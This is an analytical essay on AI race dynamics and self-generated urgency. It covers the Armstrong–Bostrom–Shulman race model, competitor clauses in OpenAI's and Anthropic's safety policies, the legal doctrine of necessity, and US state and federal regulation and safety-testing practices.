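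Lindsay is also suspicious because he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He defines AGI strictly, as one system that exceeds people in all cognitive abilities, but a figure so close to zero is hard to defend after the progress of 2026. His point about incentives doesn't depend on the forecast, because companies can profit from exaggerating a technology that is also dangerous. Experiments can test the separate question of whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms.

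### Should campaigners say what they fear?

Campaigners are sometimes advised to talk about lost jobs, terrorists with chatbots or data centres' water use instead of superintelligence. Soares thinks this is dishonest and likely to backfire, because people notice when a speaker's arguments don't quite fit the speaker's real concern, and then lose trust. He also argues that measures against fake videos would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and he doubts there is time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to that one.

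Soares also thinks it is unnecessary to disguise the fear. At one dinner, people worried about AI raised the danger of AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he feared self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. An official willing to dine with people worried about AI may not be typical, but a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence suggests that he was not alone. Soares's argument answers people who share his fear and want him to hide it, but not O'Sullivan, who thinks the fear itself is misdirected.

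Soares holds the July letter to the same standard. The signers began by writing that AI could help create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thinks the real disagreement among experts is whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would have to close it. He also objects to the phrase "address emerging risks", which could refer to this year's break-ins or to machines replacing humanity.

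Mowshowitz agrees that the vagueness was deliberate but defends it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The vagueness also means that nobody can tell from the letter what its signers believe, so a politician can easily attribute the same opinion to all of them, as Guterres did in 2023. A letter that gave each signer's own estimate of the danger would have prevented that, but OpenAI and Anthropic might not both have endorsed it.

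## Do AI developers create the emergency they cite?

The signers of the July 2026 letter blamed competition for keeping companies from slowing down, but that competition consists largely of what their own employers do. Urgency is self-generated when the people who cite time pressure as their reason to hurry also create that pressure.

Two companies are enough to start a self-reinforcing race. One moves up a model's release because it expects the other to release one soon. The other notices and shortens its own schedule, which confirms the first company's fear. Each can then truthfully say it is hurrying because of the other.

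AI developers did not create some of the urgency around AI. One argument for moving quickly is that patients will die waiting for cures that AI could help find, but those patients would be dying even if no AI company existed. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence before it arrives aren't making it arrive sooner. The charge of creating the emergency applies to companies that warn of approaching superintelligence, or of a rival about to build it, while doing the research that brings it closer.

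### How developers add to the pressure

New laboratories add to the pressure simply by existing, since each one founded to counter the others gives them another rival to watch.

Developers add to the urgency more directly when they use AI to build AI. When a company uses its best model to build the next one, its rivals must do the same or fall behind. If METR is right that help from AI explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the deadline has moved closer partly because of how Anthropic chose to use its models.

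Biological testing shows the effect on a small scale. In announcing its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Although biology determines how long a trial takes, Anthropic and its competitors decide how soon to release the next model.

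Investment works in a similar way, though its effect is harder to measure. People who buy shares in an AI company are paying for profits it has not yet made. The company spends much of their money on chips, which lose value as better ones appear, so it needs to earn the money back soon. Releasing better models is the obvious way to do that, but it also leads rivals to raise more money from their own investors. Funding can also make it easier for a company to wait. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay eleven days after its record stock-market debut.

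Talk of a race can also help cause one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects examples of such talk being used to oppose regulation. He quotes OpenAI warning the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google describing a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The moratorium did not become law.

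A Chinese official who read these statements could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to dominate AI and was removing its own safeguards to do so. If China then sped up its own development, American officials could cite that as proof of the urgency they had claimed. Abiri thinks each country's rush makes all of them more vulnerable, and points out that it doesn't even secure a lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

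The American half of this loop is well documented, but the Chinese half is less so. China's published plans still focus on applications, and Chinese companies that now talk about self-training models may just be copying a method that works. Race talk could push China into a race for superintelligence, but so far there is little evidence that it has.

### The race as a calculation

In a short paper written years before ChatGPT, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how careful competing teams would be if each wanted to build the first powerful AI. Every team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so:

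score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.6 and team B has 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. If both take full precautions, a safety level of 1, A scores −0.4 and B scores −0.5, so A wins and nothing goes wrong. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety to 0.89, which raises its score to −0.39. A then cuts to 0.98, B cuts again to 0.87, and so on. Each cut is small, and the team has a good reason to make it because it puts that team back in the lead.

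The cutting stops only when A's safety has fallen to 0.1, because B then can't get ahead even if it takes no precautions. A still wins, as it would have at the start, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 90 per cent.

With less enmity the cutting stops sooner. If A leads by Δ, then B can win only by accepting a safety level just below s − Δ. That is not worth doing once it gains B no more than letting A win:

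s − Δ = s × (1 − e), so s = Δ / e

Where Δ / e comes to more than 1, the leader takes full precautions. The formula gives these chances of disaster:

| A's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A close race is dangerous because the leader has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between rivals allows as much extra safety as doubling the lead, so companies and governments have good reason to build trust even if neither will give up its position.

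The formula also shows how false race talk can do harm. A team with a true lead of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.5 at full enmity. If its leaders wrongly believe the lead is only 0.1, they will cut safety to 0.1, just as they would if the rival really were that close.

### More teams, more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between zero and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. At full enmity and with µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

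| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

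More surprisingly, in the model it is always at least as safe for teams to be ignorant of everyone's capabilities as to know them. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, but it knows that the cut would make its AI more dangerous if it won. A team that can see a rival just behind knows exactly how much safety to cut to stay ahead.

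Public leaderboards now show companies and governments, to the day, how far apart the leading AI systems are. Taken literally, Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that these leaderboards are a hazard. Abolishing them for that reason would be rash, because countries can't agree to slow down together without knowing where each stands. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

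### How far to trust the model

Nobody can measure a real company's safety as 0.1, so the percentages are illustrations. The useful results are that closer races, more hostility and (usually) more competitors all reduce caution.

The model also leaves out things that matter. It has one race with one finish, so nobody learns from a small accident along the way. There is no government, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Precautions always slow a team down, but in practice customers often prefer an AI system that reliably does what they ask, so work on reliability can help a company compete. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, such as uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity, but leave them for others.

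The model is too optimistic because it assumes that teams know the exact chance of disaster at each level of safety, which real developers have to guess. A company that underestimates the danger will cut safety more than the model predicts, and optimists are probably more likely than pessimists to found AI companies.

The model also doesn't include time, so it can explain why a race would make the first powerful AI more dangerous, but not why the race would make it arrive sooner. The evidence for that part of the loop has to come from what companies do.

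### Safety policies with a clause about rivals

Two leading developers have written the loop into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers models that could cause severe harm. It requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability, which could make an existing danger much worse. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of danger, also needs them during development.

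OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release could raise risk in the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the clause as a way of "responding to shifts in the frontier landscape".

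The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse, because OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing to help with a weapon if anyone can already get that help from a careless company's model. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, since one company's runaway AI doesn't make another's harmless. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out lower safeguards against loss of control, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

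If every developer adopted and obeyed this clause, standards would not fall indefinitely, because every other company would have to keep its standards above those of the least careful developer. But that developer would determine how low the others could go, and any newcomer with worse practices could allow them to go lower still.

The clause could soon matter. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to finish. If OpenAI's models are reaching that level, its competitors' models probably will too, and some may have weaker safeguards.

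Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with two lists. The first covers steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and the second covers stricter steps it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

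Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as with the biological tests, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model seemed to reach one.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

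The current text puts more weight on competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. When the policy changed, an executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

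Competition wasn't the only motive for the revision. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led it says they pushed for it for about a year and thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. The new version also requires regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and METR used that provision to criticise Anthropic in November.

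Still, Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew its promise because a rival might be careless, whereas OpenAI must show that a rival has been careless before lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic's revision is an unusual closing-window argument, in which the company acts early to keep its freedom to continue.

One of its stated reasons is also partly the industry's own doing. AI companies supplied some of the talk of a race that helped create the climate in which Washington put competitiveness ahead of safety. OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic, made the statements Abiri quotes, but Amodei has also warned about China, and a politician who wants fewer rules can quote him selectively.

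### When would Anthropic still wait?

An appendix to the new policy lists what Anthropic will do in various competitive situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay development for as long as it needs to do so. If one competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to keep up, but won't necessarily delay development.

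Anthropic makes no matching promise for the case where rivals are close behind and careless. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it has since delayed a training run that nothing in the appendix clearly required it to delay. But the model predicts the least caution when a careless rival is close behind, and that is also when the public would most want a commitment. In effect, the safety Anthropic promises in the appendix depends on the size of its lead, as in Armstrong's formula.

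In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it intends to mark what it calls highly capable models. Whether Anthropic must now keep the first promise therefore depends mostly on how close its competitors are, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

### Do people owe more for an emergency they made?

Gardiner makes an argument about geoengineering that applies to anyone who prepares for a disaster of their own making. In the case for "arming the future", the coming emergency is something that simply happens, and the question is how the present generation can help. Gardiner replies that preparing for an emergency is morally different when the emergency will result from your own failure.

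Someone who puts other people in a terrible position owes them more than an unpleasant way out. That person also has to help them find better alternatives and compensate them for what those alternatives cost. Gardiner thinks the present generation might owe future people a very large compensation fund, or might have to run graver risks itself to spare them those risks. People owe more if they let the crisis develop partly because they expected others to deal with it.

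For an AI developer, the equivalent of "arming the future" is safety research on models that the developer is making more dangerous. This research is worth having, but on Gardiner's reasoning it doesn't settle what the developer owes. People who lawfully run dangerous businesses usually have to pay for the damage they cause, so a developer may owe something even in the view of someone who sees nothing wrong in building AI and objects to the word "failure".

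Gardiner also worries that preparation can bring the emergency about. Large projects create institutions whose job is to promote them, and people dislike abandoning what they have already paid for. To show what is wrong with such planning, he imagines a family that expects climate chaos and starts training for it now, with a fortified camp in the wilderness and combat lessons in place of school. Fighting for survival might well be better than starving, but Gardiner calls preparing this way while the chaos is still avoidable "an unacceptable evasion of moral responsibility".

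The family in Gardiner's camp example does nothing to cause the chaos. But a developer that prepares for a race by buying chips, hiring researchers and training stronger models is already racing, and its rivals can't see whether it is acting out of fear or ambition. Preparation is therefore more likely to bring about the feared emergency in AI than in Gardiner's example. Some kinds of preparation, though, such as work on verifying agreements, give rivals no reason to speed up.

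### The law of necessity

Governments that break international law sometimes plead that they had no choice. The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft and codify international law, set conditions for that plea in Article 25 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The breach must have been the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states involved or of the international community. Even then, a state cannot use the plea if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

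The best-known case concerns a dam on the Danube that Hungary agreed to in a 1977 treaty and later abandoned, citing the danger to the environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary "had helped, by act or omission" to bring about the situation it complained of. *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (Diamond, 2021) explains that the court reached this conclusion because Hungary had known of the environmental risks when it signed and had sped up the work shortly before abandoning it. An AI company whose founders warned of the dangers early on, and which then sped up development, would be in much the same position.

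Tribunals don't apply the rule consistently. After Argentina's economic collapse around the turn of the century, foreign investors brought many claims, and Argentina pleaded necessity. One tribunal found "no serious evidence in the record" that the country had contributed to the crisis. Another decided that years of government policy had "created a fertile ground" for it. Only two of the many tribunals that considered this question sided with Argentina.

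Diamond concludes that almost no state could meet the test in a pandemic, because nearly every government will have contributed in some way. The same objection applies to AI, because every frontier developer has added something to the race and would fail a strict test, including one that joined mainly to make the technology safer. Under the commission's commentary, however, a contribution counts only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". A company whose models set the pace would still fail, but a small follower might pass.

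Applying Article 25 to companies is only an analogy. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* explicitly leave aside the responsibility of organisations that are not states. A company that builds a powerful model quickly usually breaks no law, so it has no unlawful act to excuse. It wants to be excused for breaking a promise, or exempted from a rule that does not exist yet. The article could apply directly to the United States or China if either broke an international obligation and blamed the AI race. The principle that people should not profit from a necessity they helped to create still carries over to companies.

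### "No company can end the race alone"

Developers have a serious reply to this criticism. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on.

Armstrong's model supports this only when there are enough close competitors. In the two-team example, with A ahead by 0.1 and enmity at 1, suppose A commits to full precautions and B believes it. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.9, and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster is about 10 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if both race, so one team can end the race by withdrawing. At an enmity of 0.5, A would even be better off by its own values, since racing is worth 0.2 to it and withdrawing is worth about 0.45.

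With a third team of capability 0.4, however, A's sacrifice achieves nothing, because B and C race each other. At full enmity, B's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk returns to 90 per cent. Frontier AI looks more like this three-team case, since several companies are within a few months of one another, so the reply is mostly right about stopping.

A company can't justify its part in the race just by saying that it can't stop it. It can still decide whether to push the frontier forward. It can also make a conditional offer, as in Irving's plan for a pause that ends if nobody joins, or support a law that binds its rivals too. Every company can give the same excuse, and if it excuses one of them it excuses all of them, which leaves nobody responsible for a race that consists entirely of their decisions.

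### "A self-made emergency is still an emergency"

The other reply is that responding to the emergency should come before assigning blame for it. If a careless camper starts a forest fire, the people in its path need help no matter who is to blame, and the camper should help too. Similarly, if superintelligence is two years away, governments have two years to prepare, no matter whose research shortened the time.

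Showing that OpenAI or Anthropic helped create a deadline doesn't show that the deadline is false. Critics who make this argument would still need a separate reason for ignoring the deadline.

Much of the AI emergency depends on work that developers continue every day, unlike a wildfire that keeps burning after the camper who started it has left. By continuing that work, developers help make the problem urgent. Efforts to reduce the risks are useful, but it would be odd to discuss speeding them up without also discussing the work that adds to the risks.

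Some of the danger already exists and would remain even if developers stopped all new training. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and the best of these models are only months behind the frontier in hacking. Hospitals, banks and governments therefore need defences whatever developers do next.

### Who pays, who judges and what can stop

When developers have helped create the urgency, they should be the first to bear the burden of dealing with it. They could pay for defences against AI-assisted attacks, for outside evaluators and for compensation when their models do harm. Waiting has drawbacks too, and a leading company should expect to give up some of its lead for safety before it asks the public to accept more risk. The law of necessity supports this, because Article 27 leaves open whether a state must compensate others for the losses it caused, even when its plea succeeds.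 Anthropic gave up part of its lead so that defenders could use Mythos first.

People who helped to create an emergency should not be the only judges of whether it exists or what it permits. OpenAI now decides whether a rival has been careless enough to justify lowering its own safeguards, and Anthropic decides whether its lead is large enough to require a delay. Each has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic accepts this point in its policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until a government sets that up, OpenAI and Anthropic could let an outside evaluator make the decisions they now make themselves and publish the results.

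Finally, the remedies have to include slowing down. A developer who says AI is moving too fast for legislators, while helping to set that pace, needs to explain why it can't move more slowly. "Our rivals won't wait" may be a good explanation. It supports an agreement or a law that makes the rivals wait too, which is what Amodei now asks for. It is a much weaker reason for dropping safety rules to go faster, because the rivals would then have the same reason to drop theirs.

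## What has urgency displaced in AI policy and testing?

Since 2024, American politicians and AI companies have several times dropped a safeguard, or tried to, because a rival was close or a launch date was near. Urgency can displace the safeguard itself, such as a safety test before release, or the deliberation about whether to have it. Either can be lost without the other, since a legislature can debate a safety rule for months and still end up without it, and a president can impose one overnight without consulting anybody.

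### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Congress had passed nothing similar, so the bill would in effect have set a national standard, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives. Transformer quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The warning didn't specify when this would happen, so the same argument could be used against any safety rule at any time.

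Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to basic uses as well as risky ones. He wanted rules better grounded in evidence, and promised not to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor called the risks urgent and advised caution in the same message. He would have welcomed the objections while there was still time to amend the bill.

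The China campaign came before Newsom's veto, but the reasons he gave are not evidence that it caused the veto. Lobbyists may have influenced him without his saying so. He did note that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which could suggest he worried about driving companies away, but that is a different concern from fear of China.

In this case the legislature did deliberate, debating SB 1047 for months. California lost the testing requirement when Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that does part of what SB 1047 would have done. Since January 2026 large developers have had to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they still largely decide which tests to run.

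### Overriding the states

Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works with lawmakers, predicted after the veto that other states would copy SB 1047, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. In 2025 opponents of such laws tried to block them nationwide. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May, as part of a tax and spending bill.

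Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that month that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting "European-style regulations". The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In March, OpenAI had proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, and warned that such a patchwork could undermine American leadership. States would have given up binding rules before Congress had written replacements.

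The ten-year moratorium on state laws was also far longer than its supporters' argument could justify, since the deadline they cited for the race was only two or three years away.

On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December, President Trump tried again to block such laws with an executive order that also cited a race with adversaries. A president can't repeal a state's law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. California's SB 53 still took effect a few weeks later.

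A small company may struggle to follow fifty different state laws, which is an argument for a single national rule that has nothing to do with China. That argument supports passing a federal law, which takes deliberation, but not removing the state laws first.

### The energy emergency

The United States has used formal emergency powers to supply electricity for AI. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing the demands of new technology as one reason. Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use emergency powers to let companies build power plants for AI almost immediately.

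The Interior Department then shortened environmental reviews for many energy and mining projects. Reviews that had taken up to a year would take about 14 days, and fuller reviews that had taken two years would take about 28 days. This left the public very little time to comment. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open.

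These measures are less closely connected to data centres than Trump's speech suggested, because the coal plant supplies the general grid and some of the fast reviews were for mines. Speed also cannot have been the only concern, because Trump's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, even though solar farms are among the quickest power sources to build.

The president declared the national energy emergency on his own, and in February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end it by 52 votes to 47. Officials can't really make up for a rushed review later, because a review is meant to change a project before anyone builds it.

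In July 2025, alongside his AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order to fast-track data centres, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes the plan as resting on the belief that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and benefit for decades. That may be a good reason to build power stations quickly, but it is an economic ambition, not an emergency. Governments can speed up permits through ordinary legislation, which also lets opponents argue for keeping some of the reviews.

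### Shorter safety tests

AI companies can shorten their own tests without outside approval. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

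In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months in the past. Testers had six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that month, also described its testing time as relatively short.

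OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests find what their designers thought to look for, and people usually need time to discover the rest. The reports also rely heavily on anonymous staff, who may know about one rushed model and not about others.

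Testing after a release can still be useful, but by then the public is already using the model. Some models have since had longer waits again. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos from general release for about four months, which was again the company's own choice.

### "Mutually assured deregulation"

Abiri gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief behind many of these decisions. It holds that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. For this to make sense, he argues, three assumptions must all be true:

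1. A country can turn a short burst of speed into a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than hasty, lightly regulated AI takes away.

Against the first, Abiri points out that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. Yet the gap between their best models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank that year from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Some of this narrowing is an illusion, because the gap had to close as the best models neared full marks. But the price of running a model of a given ability also fell about 280-fold in two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), which makes it much cheaper for followers to use abilities that leaders had earlier.

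On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation by making the future more predictable. His evidence is weaker here because much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Looking at a particular rule is more useful. Senator Mark Warner proposed in September 2026 that developers give a government board access to new models at least 45 days before release. If this delayed every release by 45 days, it would use up about half of the 93-day American lead over China's best open-weight model. The real loss would be smaller because developers could give the board access during their own testing.

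Abiri attacks the third assumption hardest. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally to produce AI that nobody can control. Each country would suffer from the others' carelessness as well as its own. He says China has made some of the same choices. Its final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft, though they kept strict controls on content. He admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

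Abiri argues that deregulation harms the country that does it, even when its rival deregulates too. If he is right, the United States should keep its safety rules without waiting for China. The name suggests a weaker claim, that the two countries are in a trap where each would be safer if both kept their rules but neither dares to keep them alone. In that case, the United States would need an agreement with China first.

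The best answer to Abiri starts from his own concession that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or breakthroughs in defence. Recursive self-improvement might make even a few months that valuable. If dangerous capabilities spread within months regardless of US policy, American rules can't keep those capabilities from America's enemies, but can delay the defences against them. For example, a hospital needs to find the holes in its software before hackers do, so a rule that denies it the best model could do real harm.

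That is a good argument against badly designed rules, but it doesn't support removing all rules. Mythos gave defenders a head start because Anthropic restricted who could use it, which is a safeguard. The more powerful the winner's AI becomes through recursive self-improvement, the worse it would be to lose control of it. Abiri is therefore right to reject the idea that speed is always worth more than oversight, though he hasn't shown that every rule is worth the time it takes.

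### Trump's return to safety reviews

Urgency has also increased scrutiny, sometimes by people who had earlier reduced it. When Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that had made AI companies share safety information with the government. Mythos and its hacking ability followed, and by May 2026 the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

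On June 2, Trump signed an order that lets companies submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as very close to the old requirement, except that it is voluntary. The review step had returned in a weaker form after 17 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still described the goal as deploying the best and safest technology "rapidly".

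According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the review did not stay voluntary for long. Trump's June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got approval for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework for reviewing models but did not publish it.

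The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but OpenAI itself announced that it had held the model back at the government's request. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to the secrecy, because a president who decides alone could favour one company over its competitor without anyone knowing. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

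In this case, urgency led to much scrutiny but almost no deliberation. Anyone who counts only safeguards would call this a success, but might not if a president used the same power badly.

### Evaluators, auditors and a deadline

Anthropic added outside scrutiny in the autumn because it thought AI was advancing too fast. It now works with embedded evaluators. Amodei wants to make such evaluators one of five elements of a federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

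The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, headlined its report *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. When a reporter asked why the companies deserved that trust, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

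At first the accord had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six companies that signed it agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

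This deadline speeds up scrutiny without affecting the models. It is better than no deadline, but the order is odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. They also haven't set a date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline by signing a contract and holding a meeting.

### Laws that take their time

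States and members of Congress have proposed or passed measures that companies could not abandon at will.

| Measure | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Start of 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Not enacted |
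| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Most measures 18 months after enactment |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version that December. Neither the moratorium nor the president's order stopped it. The law takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

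The federal bills are at an earlier stage. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist. A new regulator needs time to hire experts and write sensible rules, so the delay partly reflects an intention to deliberate. But anyone who accepts the forecast would want at least the evaluators to start sooner.

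Supporters of regulation have also tried to skip deliberation. On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his still-unnumbered bill by unanimous consent, which lets a bill through without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. He said every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. Earlier that month, some House Democrats had wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

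Cruz objected to Warner's request and said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He had a point, since the bill would have created a powerful new board. But a year earlier he had championed the Senate's version of the moratorium, which its supporters had put into a budget bill. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing record stock-market listings would regulate themselves. Careful deliberation would have to answer that question too, and the need for deliberation is a poor reason to do nothing if Congress never deliberates.

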